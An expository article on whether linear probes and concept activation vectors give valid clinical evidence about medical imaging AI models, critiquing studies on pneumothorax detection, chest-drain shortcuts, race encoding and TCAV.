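# Probing and concept-based explanations as clinical evidence about medical imaging models

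## Medical imaging models, their internal states and the claims made about them

A medical imaging model takes an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of skin and produces something a clinician could use, such as a score for a disease or a draft report. Modern ones are neural networks, which turn the image into long lists of numbers, transform those lists many times and compute the output from the last of them. People don't write these intermediate numbers by hand and can't tell what they represent by looking at them. Probing and concept-based explanation are two families of methods for investigating what they mean. A researcher takes numbers from inside the model and tests whether they contain information about something a radiologist has a name for, such as fluid around a lung. Some researchers also propose these results as support for using the model in diagnosis.

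Two practical worries motivate this work. The first is that newer models answer in prose, and their wrong answers can be as fluent as their right ones. According to *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a false finding can be clinically plausible while having little to do with the image. The second is that a model can score well on accuracy using a bad method. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, point out that a model can answer a question correctly from the name of the finding in the question, without using the X-ray. Opinion is divided on how much examining a model's internal states helps. Some critics think explanations made after the fact are unsuitable for high-stakes medicine, while others value them for auditing the opaque models that hospitals already have.

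### One chest X-ray through a vision-language model

Most recent work concerns vision-language models (VLMs), which either generate text from images and text or match images with text. MedGemma, a medical VLM from Google, is a convenient example because Google released its weights (the learned numbers that define the model), which outsiders need to read its internal states. OpenAI, by contrast, has not disclosed the design of GPT-4's image encoder (*MedGemma vs GPT-4*, 2025).

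Suppose someone gives the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma a chest X-ray and asks, "Is there a pneumothorax?" A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse. It often appears on the X-ray as a thin line at the lung's edge.

Software resizes the film to 896 × 896 pixels, and the image encoder, the first part of the model, cuts it into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. The encoder computes a list of numbers for each patch, and its layers mix information between patches. Google took this encoder from its general-purpose model Gemma 3, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). It then trained the encoder further on more than 33 million pairs of medical images and text, according to Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025).

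The connector then fits the encoder's output to the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this step in Gemma 3, on which MedGemma is built. The connector averages neighbouring patches into a 16 × 16 grid of 256 "image tokens", each covering a block of 56 × 56 pixels. It then multiplies each token by a learned matrix to give it the length the language model requires, 2,560 numbers. A thin line at the edge of a lung reaches the language model only as part of these averages, although the encoder has already mixed information across the film.

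The language model now has 256 positions for the image and one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the question. At each position it holds a list of 2,560 numbers, called the hidden state. Each of the model's 34 layers updates every hidden state, partly with information from other positions. The image positions alone give 34 × 256 = 8,704 hidden states, or about 22 million numbers, for one film. Because there is no single internal state to read, a researcher who reports that a model "represents" pneumothorax has picked a layer and a position, or averaged over several.

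Image positions can use information from each other in both directions, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains for Gemma 3, but a text position can use only what comes before it. If the image precedes the question, the hidden states at the image positions therefore don't depend on the question, and only later positions can combine information from both.

The answer comes from the last position. After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state there into a probability for each of the roughly 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary. For a yes-or-no question two of them matter. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, read the decision from this first answer token with the ratio

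P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

which is 0.5 when the model is on the fence. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" has 0.90, the ratio is about 0.06, a firm no.

The program then adds "No" to the row and runs the model again to produce each further token. Each new token depends on the image, the question and everything the model has generated so far, as *CWCD* (2026) explains for chest X-ray reports. When the model gives its answer before its reasons, a later sentence like "the lungs are well expanded" cannot have contributed to the "No", which itself helped to produce that sentence.

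Engineers tend to train these parts separately and join them later. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order for a radiology model: engineers adapt a language model to radiology reports, train an image encoder to match images with reports, and then tune the combination to answer questions. For the current version of MedGemma, Google kept the old image encoder frozen and trained only the language model further (Google Research and Google DeepMind, *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026). Given the same film, prepared in the same way, the old and new versions compute identical encoder outputs, so any difference in their answers arose after the encoder. An encoder can hold information that the language model never learned to use.

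Older image classifiers have fewer parts. They are image networks that output one score for each finding on a list their designers fixed in advance. They also have layers and hidden states, but they don't accept questions as input or output reasons for their scores.

Image-text matching models, such as CheXzero and BioViL, learn from chest X-rays paired with reports. One encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the text, and training makes the lists from true pairs more similar (*Exploring the Capabilities of Large Language Model Encoders for Image-Text Retrieval*, 2025). A user can look for a pneumothorax by comparing the image with "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" and taking the closer match. MedGemma's image encoder also works this way on its own, under the name MedSigLIP.

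### Where the labels come from

Nearly every method for reading a model's internal states needs labelled images, either to fit the method or to check its results. Few of those labels come from someone looking at the image. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reviews the four big public chest X-ray collections, and Kale and Bajwa describe the smaller SIIM-ACR set.

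| Dataset | Chest X-rays | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | Software that reads the radiology reports |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | The same software; radiologists labelled a small test set from the images |
| PadChest | 160,868 | Reports in Spanish, mostly by software; people reviewed 27% |
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | Software that reads the radiology reports |
| SIIM-ACR | 12,047 | Radiologists outlined each pneumothorax pixel by pixel |

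The software behind the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR labels follows hand-written rules. For most of its 14 conditions it returns "positive", "negative", "uncertain" or, if the report never mentions the condition, "blank". It makes mistakes with negation. Rafferty and Rajan print a report that concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", whose film the software labelled positive for pneumonia. Researchers also handle the uncertain and blank labels in different ways. Google's MedGemma team, for example, used two MIMIC-CXR test sets. In one, missing and uncertain labels count as negative. The team left such cases out of the other, which had labels adjudicated by radiologists.

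Better software would not solve the problem, because radiologists leave some visible findings out of their reports and include information from earlier images. For *VisualCheXbert* (2021), Jain, Smit and colleagues had a radiologist review cases in which the report and image labels disagreed. One report on an intensive-care film omitted an enlarged heart because it was not clinically relevant for such patients. Another mentioned "decreased pulmonary edema" because its writer knew the earlier films, but radiologists who had only the new film saw no edema to label. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) describes the same gap between what radiologists perceive and what they report.

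Labels from radiologists who look at the images are better for this purpose, though they cost far more. For the CheXpert test set of 500 studies, five radiologists judged every image without the report or the patient's history, and the majority vote became the label. Radiologists still disagree about whether to label a borderline effusion as present. Pixel masks like those in SIIM-ACR also mark where the finding is, so researchers can check whether a reading depends on the right part of the image. But SIIM-ACR covers only pneumothorax and does not include the patients' age or sex.

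Random errors in the test labels mostly make a reading of a model's internals look worse than it is. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can make it look better. If reports from intensive care tend to leave out enlarged hearts, a method tested on labels from those reports can score well on "enlarged heart" partly by recognising intensive-care films and predicting "no", which means it has detected a reporting habit.

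A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data without being the disease. The standard example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung). Some positive films in ChestX-ray14 were taken after treatment, so they show the tube even though the air has gone. Anyone who uses those labels to search a model for "pneumothorax" may find "chest drain" instead and have no way of noticing. Rafferty and Rajan list other possible shortcuts, including pacemakers, text markers on the film and traces of how a hospital processes its images. Adding more films from the same hospital does not help, because they contain the same shortcut.

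### Scoring predictions and judging explanations

Sensitivity is the share of people with a finding whom a model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model clears. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a pneumothorax, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity catches 80 cases and misses 20. It also raises 90 false alarms among the other 900 patients, so more than half of its alarms are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error can do, and a missed pneumothorax can be fatal.

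Both figures depend on the cut-off above which a score counts as "yes", but the AUC (area under the curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect ranking. This makes it useful for comparing methods, but it can be misleading. If a VLM gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2 on every film with a pneumothorax and 0.1 on every film without, its AUC is 1.0, yet at the usual cut-off of 0.5 it misses every pneumothorax. Some studies therefore report balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for any model that always gives the same answer.

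Explanations need their own standards. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a human expert, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws this distinction for language-processing systems and warns that "plausible but unfaithful" may be the worst combination. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, applies the distinction to scans.

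In one example from *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave MedGemma a photograph of a melanoma. The model diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a different skin cancer, and described the lesion in support. When they covered the lesion, the model gave the same diagnosis and the same explanation. The explanation sounds like a dermatologist's reasoning, but with the lesion covered, the model could not have based its diagnosis on the features it listed.

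An explanation can also be faithful to the model but implausible to a clinician. A heatmap that highlights a chest drain looks absurd as an explanation for "pneumothorax", but if the model does rely on the drain, the heatmap is faithful and the radiologist has learned something important about the model. A clinician can judge plausibility by looking at the heatmap, but judging faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

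### Three claims

Research on the inside of medical models supports, or seems to support, three different claims.

The weakest claim is that a model's hidden states encode a finding, meaning that one can predict the finding from them. The usual evidence is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the hidden states without changing the model.

A stronger claim is that the model uses this information for its answer. Accurately predicting the information from hidden states cannot establish this, because a hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect anything the model computes afterwards. To test the claim, researchers have to change the information inside the model and check whether the answer changes.

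The claim that matters to patients is that information about a model's internal states makes clinical decisions better or safer. This claim is about doctors as well as models, so testing it means comparing the decisions of clinicians who have the information with those of clinicians who don't.

An invented case shows how much these can differ. A young man comes to an emergency department short of breath. His X-ray shows a small pneumothorax and no chest drain. The hospital's VLM answers "No" and adds that the lungs are well expanded.

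A research team trained a probe for pneumothorax on the layer 20 hidden state at the last position of the question. The probe reached an AUC of 0.90 on films that radiologists had outlined by hand, none of which showed a drain. Its score on this man's film is high, so the finding is encoded in that hidden state.

The team then edits that hidden state, first to raise the probe's measure of pneumothorax and then to lower it. The probability of "Yes" stays at 0.06 both times. At the place they tested, the model does not use the information the probe found. It may answer "No" because "Yes" rarely followed such questions in training.

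The hospital has added an on-screen panel that correctly lists the findings encoded in the model, including pneumothorax. The doctor had been wondering about a faint line near the top of the lung. She takes the panel and the answer together to mean that the model considered a pneumothorax and ruled it out. She sends the man home, which is a worse decision than she would have made without the panel.

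Perhaps the hospital should have shown the probe's score as a warning. It would then be using the probe as a detector, and would have to choose a cut-off and measure the probe's sensitivity and specificity on local patients, as with any other detector. A good result would be a reason to use the probe, but not a reason for the doctor to trust the VLM the next time it answers "No".

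## Studies that read findings from a model's internal states

The hospital's research team in the invented case used a linear probe, the simplest tool for looking inside a model. Fitting one requires access to the model's hidden states, a few hundred labelled images and very little computing. A probe can easily score well for the wrong reason, so how researchers fit and test it matters more than the score.

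### Fitting a linear probe

MedGemma and the question "Is there a pneumothorax?" serve as the example again. To find out whether the model encodes the finding, a researcher collects films with known labels and then does the following.

1. Freeze the model. Its weights stay as Google released them, so fitting the probe can't teach the model anything.
2. Run each film through the model with the question and save the hidden state h at one layer and one position, usually the last position before the answer.
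3. Set some patients aside for testing.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the other patients' hidden states.
5. Score the patients set aside and compute the AUC.

The logistic regression in step 4 is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each of the 2,560 numbers in h, and b is a single offset. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid then converts w·h + b into a probability, so a total of 1.2 becomes 0.77 and −1.2 becomes 0.23. Fitting searches for the w and b that give high probabilities to films with a pneumothorax and low probabilities to films without one, usually with a penalty on large weights.

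The probe is deliberately simple. A large neural network trained on the hidden states could learn to compute the diagnosis, much as it could from raw pixels, so its success would be little evidence about MedGemma. A weighted sum can compute much less, so if it separates the two groups of patients, MedGemma had already put the information into a form that is easy to read.

### How a probe can succeed for no good reason

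A probe with 2,561 adjustable numbers can almost always sort 864 films perfectly, even if their labels were assigned by coin toss, because it has more unknowns than equations to satisfy. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that, barring special alignments among the points, a linear classifier on d numbers can reproduce every possible labelling of d + 1 cases and half of all labellings of 2(d + 1) cases. For MedGemma, that means every labelling of 2,561 films and half the labellings of 5,122. The coin-toss probe gets an AUC of only about 0.5 on new patients, so only results on new patients count as evidence.

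The films used to test a probe have to come from patients who are not in the training set. ChestX-ray14 averages between three and four films per patient. If the same patient's films are in both sets, the probe can use a feature such as a pacemaker to predict the label it learned for that patient.

Reporting only the best of many layers can inflate the AUC. With 432 positive and 432 negative films, the AUC of a layer with no information varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.02. Someone who tried 28 such layers and reported the best would get about 0.54 by luck if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers aren't independent, so the real figure is lower. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer inside cross-validation. They divide the patients into five groups, pick the layer using four of them, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the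 test group. Kale and Bajwa found that the best layer of Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose VLM, had an AUC of 0.634, which fell to 0.578 when they chose the layer this way.

A probe can pass all of these tests and still have learned something other than the concept it was trained to detect. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this in language models. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict these labels. The model can't have encoded the random labels, so the probe can only predict them by memorising the label for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Probes that were small neural networks were much less selective than linear probes.

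Applying the idea to medical images requires something that appears in both the training and test sets, as words do. In a proper split, no patient appears in both sets, but scanners, hospitals and stock question wordings do, and a probe can memorise any of them.

Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2022) also argues that a probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, and that a probe measures an association between hidden states and labels in one dataset, not how the model behaves. Both points apply directly to medicine.

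### Two models that never report a pneumothorax

Kale and Bajwa used probes to investigate the failure of some VLMs to report pneumothorax. They asked five open VLMs 6,048 yes-or-no questions about ChestX-ray14 films, with 432 positive and 432 negative films for each of seven findings, balanced by age and sex. Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical VLM built from it, answered "no" to all 864 questions about pneumothorax. Lingshu, another medical VLM built from Qwen2.5-VL, identified 67% of the positive cases, and MedGemma identified 38%.

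Changing the test did little to reduce the models' failure to detect pneumothorax. Qwen2.5-VL missed every case under four different phrasings of the question, and neither failing model did any better on 100 positive films at full resolution. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times the size found 19 of 432 cases. When required to answer in one word, HuatuoGPT-Vision answered "yes" for 79% of films with a nodule but only 6% of those with a pneumothorax. On SIIM-ACR, where radiologists had outlined the trapped air, both models again missed all 432 cases, including the 144 largest.

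Kale and Bajwa examined whether these models fail to encode the pneumothorax or encode it and answer "no" anyway. They trained probes on the last layer's hidden state at the position where the answer begins. Every film came with the same question, so the probe couldn't rely on differences in wording. They also computed an AUC from each model's preference for "Yes" over "No".

| Model | Cases caught, ChestX-ray14 | AUC of the model's own yes/no preference | Probe AUC, ChestX-ray14 | Probe AUC, only positives without a drain | Probe AUC, SIIM-ACR |
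|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 38% | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.631 | 0.891 |
| Lingshu | 67% | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.598 | 0.851 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 0% | 0.641 | 0.613 | 0.411 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0% | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.421 | 0.716 |

They conclude, mainly from the SIIM-ACR figures, that the two failing models represent pneumothorax internally but suppress it at the output. The claim is appealing because it suggests that a small change at the end of the model might fix the failure.

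"Suppress" seems too strong a word for the ChestX-ray14 results, though. To produce a token's probability, a language model multiplies the last hidden state by that token's own list of weights, u, and subtracts a constant that is the same for every token. In the difference between two tokens the constant cancels:

log P(Yes) − log P(No) = (u_Yes − u_No)·h

(This equation leaves out a rescaling of h just before the step, and Kale and Bajwa also added up variants such as "yes" and "YES".) The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the hidden state, so the model's yes/no preference is already a linear probe, with weights that came with the model. In three of the four models, that preference ranked the ChestX-ray14 films better than the probe the researchers trained, so the trained probe didn't find anything on those films that the output lacked.

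As Kale and Bajwa point out, the output failed because of the cut-off. On films with a pneumothorax, Qwen2.5-VL's yes/no ratio averaged 0.026, and it never exceeded 0.5. Moving the cut-off would help very little, because an AUC of 0.586 means the output ranks films poorly whatever the cut-off.

They also report that pneumothorax is easiest to decode in the early layers of the failing models and becomes harder to decode in later ones, while in the working models it is easiest to decode in the late layers. For Qwen2.5-VL, the drop is from 0.578 to 0.545. The 95% interval around the second figure alone (0.507 to 0.583) includes the first, so the drop is weak evidence for a mechanism.

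Even the better SIIM-ACR figures are modest in clinical terms. If the scores for films with and without a pneumothorax follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.716 that catches 80% of pneumothoraces also wrongly flags about half of the films without one.

### Trapped air or a chest drain?

The bigger worry is that the probes found chest drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) combined ChestX-ray14's official test set with hand-assigned drain labels. Of the 2,665 pneumothorax films, 1,692 (63%) showed a drain. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) reported that the share was over 70% in another dataset, and that a detector's sensitivity dropped by 13.2% on films without a drain.

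Kale and Bajwa ran several checks for the problem. In one, they kept only the positive films without a visible drain, and the AUC fell for every model, including from 0.786 to 0.598 for Lingshu. The subset had only 92 films, and they used a model rather than a person to identify the drains. If the comparison kept all 432 negative films, the sampling error is about 0.07 either way, so Lingshu's true AUC could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.66.

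The failing models' AUCs fell to 0.411 and 0.421. An AUC below 0.5 means that a probe ranks patients with a pneumothorax below patients without one more often than not. A probe that had learned to detect drains would do this, because some of the negative films also show drains, and these would score higher than drain-free pneumothoraces. If drain-free cases were simply harder, perhaps because the air pockets are smaller, the AUC would fall towards 0.5 but not below it.

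Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, deliberately created an extreme case of shortcut learning by training an image classifier on CheXpert films in which drains and pneumothorax mostly occurred together. Its AUC was 0.995 on test films with both or neither, and 0.23 on test films with only one.

If Kale and Bajwa refitted the probes for this check, the AUCs of 0.411 and 0.421 could also be an artifact of cross-validation, which can push an AUC below 0.5 when there are so few positive cases and the signal is so weak. Under either explanation, the check gives no evidence that the two failing models encode a pneumothorax when there is no drain.

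A classifier can perform poorly on some films and still encode information about the disease. When Kina and Petersen rescaled their classifier's scores separately for films with and without drains, the AUC on films that showed a drain or the disease but not both rose from 0.23 to 0.73. They did not retrain the classifier, so its scores already contained information about the disease, which the drain's effect on the scores had masked.

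In another check, Kale and Bajwa tried to remove information about drains from the model's hidden states. They found a direction d that tracks drains, scaled it to length one, replaced each film's hidden state h with h − (h·d)d, and measured the AUC again. It changed by at most 0.067. This result is reassuring only if the model keeps everything about drains in that one direction, and a model can spread the same information over many. The check would be more convincing if it showed that a new probe could no longer find the drain after the removal.

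The remaining dataset, SIIM-ACR, isn't independent, although Kale and Bajwa call it that and treat it as the decisive test. *Leveraging anatomical constraints with uncertainty for pneumothorax segmentation* describes it as a subset of ChestX-ray14. The radiologists' outlines are new, but the films come from the same collection, and some may be in both of Kale and Bajwa's samples.

The outlines guarantee that each positive film shows trapped air, which rules out patients whose lung had already re-expanded. A film can still show a chest drain, because a drain takes time to work and air may remain soon after a doctor inserts it. *Automated Identification of Challenging Samples* (2024), a study of SIIM-ACR, starts from the premise that pneumothorax cases are easy for a model when a drain is present and hard when it is absent. Kina and Petersen found enough drains among the SIIM-ACR positives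 to assemble a training set in which 75% of the positives had one.

The positive and negative films may differ in other ways too. Kale and Bajwa balanced ChestX-ray14 by age and sex but couldn't do the same for SIIM-ACR, which also doesn't give the direction of the X-ray beam. Patients too ill to stand usually get a front-to-back film, and a probe could learn to recognise those films.

So the AUCs of 0.716 and 0.746 may reflect pneumothorax, drains, sicker patients or some mixture. Rerunning the probes on drain-free positives against drain-free negatives could settle much of this with little extra work, because drain labels for SIIM-ACR already exist. *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022) supplied them, and Kina and Petersen reused them. Until the probes are rerun, the claim that the failing models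 encode pneumothorax is plausible but unproven. The case is better for Lingshu and MedGemma, which both stayed above 0.5 without drains and report many pneumothoraces when prompted.

Pedersen and colleagues probed MedCLIP, an image-text matching model, at 17 points in its image encoder. The last probe detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without. Each figure compares positive and negative films with the same drain status, so the probe could not have separated them by detecting drains. MedCLIP's encoder therefore appears to hold information about pneumothorax itself. The weak point is that software labelled the negative films for drains. The team looked at five films and found a drain in three that the software had labelled drain-free. Such errors would mostly lower the 0.812, because a probe that responds to drains would score those negative films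 too high.

Other networks rely on drains far more. For an older classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, Pedersen and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without, and they report that *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found the same pattern in CheXpert. They also interpret their own layer-by-layer results as signs of a shortcut in MedCLIP. Their probes were overconfident, so a hospital would have to recalibrate the probability p on local patients before showing it to doctors.

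### Answering exam questions from hidden states

Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026), in *MedProb*, asked more broadly whether a VLM's hidden states contain the right answer when it gets a medical question wrong. They used three sets of questions about medical images, PATH-VQA (pathology) and SLAKE and VQA-RAD (mostly radiology), and kept only questions with fixed answer options, most of them yes-or-no. For each model, they saved the hidden state at the last prompt position in every layer, trained a probe on up to 1,000 labelled questions to predict the correct option, and picked the best layer on separate validation data.

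The probes scored much higher than the models' own answers. Gemma 4B, the general-purpose model behind the small MedGemma, averaged 57.05% when asked the questions directly and 79.47% when a probe read its hidden states. Probing also cut the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's lead over Gemma 4B from 12 points to 2.5. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is extracting knowledge from VLMs, not a lack of knowledge in them.

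But the probe was given up to 1,000 questions with their answers, and the prompted model was given none. A probe could learn from those examples how questions whose answer is "yes" tend to be worded in a dataset, which has nothing to do with the image.

The team tested for this in two models by retraining the probe with a black image in place of every real one. For Llama 3.2 11B, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 67.2% on SLAKE and from 76.0% to 68.4% on VQA-RAD. Results for Qwen3-VL 8B were nearly the same, and pairing questions with the wrong images had a similar effect. The probe therefore does use the image. But guessing gets about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so most of the probe's advantage over guessing on VQA-RAD remained without the real images. The probe with black images (68.4%) also did as well on VQA-RAD as Llama's own answers with the real ones (68.1%).

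There is no such control for PATH-VQA, where the gains were largest (Gemma 4B went from 57.0% to 86.4%). Two other results make it hard to dismiss explanations based on wording for this dataset. Models as different as the 1-billion-parameter InternVL3 and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored within four points of each other under the probe. And after VLMs were fine-tuned on PATH-VQA's own training questions, their answers became as accurate as the probe. On SLAKE and VQA-RAD, the probe remained more accurate even after fine-tuning (84.7% against 79.5%, and 70.3% against 59.5%), which is the best evidence in the paper that the models hold usable information that doesn't reach their answers.

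To avoid rambling or badly formatted replies, the team also took the option to which each model gave the highest probability as its answer. Averaged over three models and three datasets, this raised accuracy from 59.8% to 64.4%, still far below the probe's 78.6%. Nourbakhsh and colleagues infer that the probe captures more of what the model represents. Qwen2.5-VL's pneumothorax answers suggest another explanation, since a model can rank cases better than chance and still choose "no" every time. A fairer comparison would use the model's own probabilities, with a cut-off fitted to the same 1,000 examples.

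The most telling numbers are in an appendix, where the team trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another.

| Model and test set | Model's own answers | Probe trained on the same dataset | Best probe trained on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 1B, PATH-VQA | 62.8% | 82.2% | 63.0% |
| InternVL3 1B, SLAKE | 75.7% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| InternVL3 1B, VQA-RAD | 65.0% | 72.6% | 61.6% |
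| Qwen3-VL 2B, PATH-VQA | 56.8% | 83.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, SLAKE | 77.8% | 84.1% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, VQA-RAD | 64.6% | 73.0% | 60.8% |

On datasets it wasn't trained on, the probe has almost no advantage over asking the model directly, and often does worse. The exception was an early version of LLaVA, which answers at about chance level when asked. Some loss is natural, since pathology slides and chest films have little in common, but the advantage also disappears between SLAKE and VQA-RAD, which overlap a great deal. A good part of what the probe learned from its 1,000 examples was specific to the dataset.

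The paper's other headline result is that the general-purpose VLM did better under the probe than its medically trained version in 6 of 14 pairs. With test sets of 263 to 500 questions, differences of two or three points are within sampling error, and 11 of the 14 pairs differ by no more than that. In one of the other three, MedGemma 4B scored 4.9 points below Gemma 4B. But MedGemma is ahead in the paper's layer-by-layer comparison of the same two models, and it's hard to see how both results can be right.

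The other two exceptions are versions of MediX-R1, which beat their general counterparts by 11.3 and 3.7 points. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, might be the reason. MediX-R1's developers also trained it on questions from all three datasets. That can't fully explain the gains, because MedMO was also trained on all three and gained nothing. However, MedVLThinker, which was trained with reinforcement learning but not on those datasets, gained only one or two points.

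Nourbakhsh and colleagues state most of their study's limits. The probe needs labelled data, most questions have only two answer choices, and a high score doesn't show that the model uses the information or that the information amounts to clinical knowledge. Given these limits, their conclusion about what VLMs "know" is too strong.

### Race in chest X-rays

Radiology researchers had already debated what it means for a model to encode something. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict self-reported race from medical images. On chest X-rays, the AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, although radiologists can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Body mass index, breast density and the mix of diseases explained little of the networks' performance.

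This showed only that the images contain information about race, not whether a network trained to detect disease also picks it up. The natural way to test that is to freeze the disease network and train a new output layer, or probe, to predict race. When the probe succeeded, many readers took this as a sign that the network was using race in its diagnoses.

Glocker and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) that a model doesn't necessarily use race to detect disease just because a new layer can predict race from its hidden state. The new layer is trained with its own weights, so it can use numbers in the hidden state that barely affect the disease output. The researchers recommended combining several kinds of evidence. One was to resample the test set so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease,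 which removed part of the difference in error rates between groups. Another was to check whether the directions in the hidden states that separate sick from healthy patients also separate racial groups.

Later work made the worry more concrete without overturning that argument. Yang and colleagues, in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), compared many models across radiology, dermatology and eye imaging. They found that models that encoded less demographic information were often fairer on data from new hospitals. This is stronger evidence of a link between encoding and harm than a probe alone can provide, but it is still a correlation between models. Lotter (2024) found that technical settings for taking and processing chest X-rays influence a network's predictions of race. A probe labelled "race" may therefore partly be detecting how different hospitals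 take X-rays, which is the same problem as in the chest-drain case.

### How much weight a good probe result can bear

Suppose a team reruns the pneumothorax probe on new patients from another hospital, fixes the layer in advance, and compares only films with the same drain status and type of view. If the AUC is 0.85 and the same procedure on a black image gives 0.5, the team could fairly say that this layer holds information about pneumothorax that a weighted sum can extract and that isn't explained by drains or the type of view. Neither Kale and Bajwa nor Nourbakhsh and colleagues have met that standard yet, and meeting it would take more labelling than computing.

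A poor result would be harder to interpret. The information could be at another position, be spread over several layers, or need more than a weighted sum to read. A probe that fails with 92 positive films might succeed with 9,000. A hospital therefore can't conclude from a failed probe that its model has no information about a finding, or from a successful one that the finding affected the model's "No".

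## Concept directions checked against images altered on purpose

To use concept activation vectors, researchers start with a linear probe and calculate whether the score for a diagnosis would rise or fall if the hidden state moved slightly towards the concept. They can then check the calculation by changing the image itself, for example by drawing surgical ink marks on a photograph of skin.

### From a probe to a sensitivity score

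Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the method for image classifiers. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an older classifier's pneumothorax score depends on chest drains. A researcher fits a linear probe, with weights w, that separates films with a drain from films without one by their hidden state a at one layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is those weights scaled to length one:

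v = w / ‖w‖

The probe draws a flat boundary between the two groups, and v points straight across it, towards the films with drains.

Let f(a) be the pneumothorax score that the rest of the network computes from a. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is the directional derivative

S = lim(ε→0) [f(a + εv) − f(a)] / ε = ∇f(a)·v

The gradient ∇f(a) gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in a. Its dot product with v is S, the rate of change in the "drain" direction. The gradient usually differs from film to film, so S does too. Kim and colleagues summarise a class of images with the TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs"), the share of images in the class with S above zero.

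As a small example, suppose the hidden state has only two numbers and w is (3, 4). The length of w is 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). Five films with a pneumothorax give these results.

| Film | Gradient of the pneumothorax score | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| 3 | (1.5, −1) | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 |
| 5 | (1, −2) | 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0 |

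The TCAV score is the fraction of sensitivities that are positive, regardless of their size. Four of the five are positive here, so the score is 0.8, and drains appear to raise the model's output. But the average sensitivity is zero, because the fifth film's negative sensitivity cancels the other four.

Any two sets of images produce a vector, even two random sets, so a vector may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with a new random set of negative images, and use a t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the scores with those of vectors fitted to random images. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) used 20 negative sets for each concept. These tests catch vectors that depend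 on a particular choice of negatives, but every refit uses the same positive images. If every "drain" film came from intensive care, all 500 vectors would point partly towards intensive care and the concept would still pass the test.

Kim and colleagues first checked TCAV on photographs where they could find out separately what a network had relied on. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in captioned pictures, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see which ones had relied on the captions. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty online workers tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, and were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

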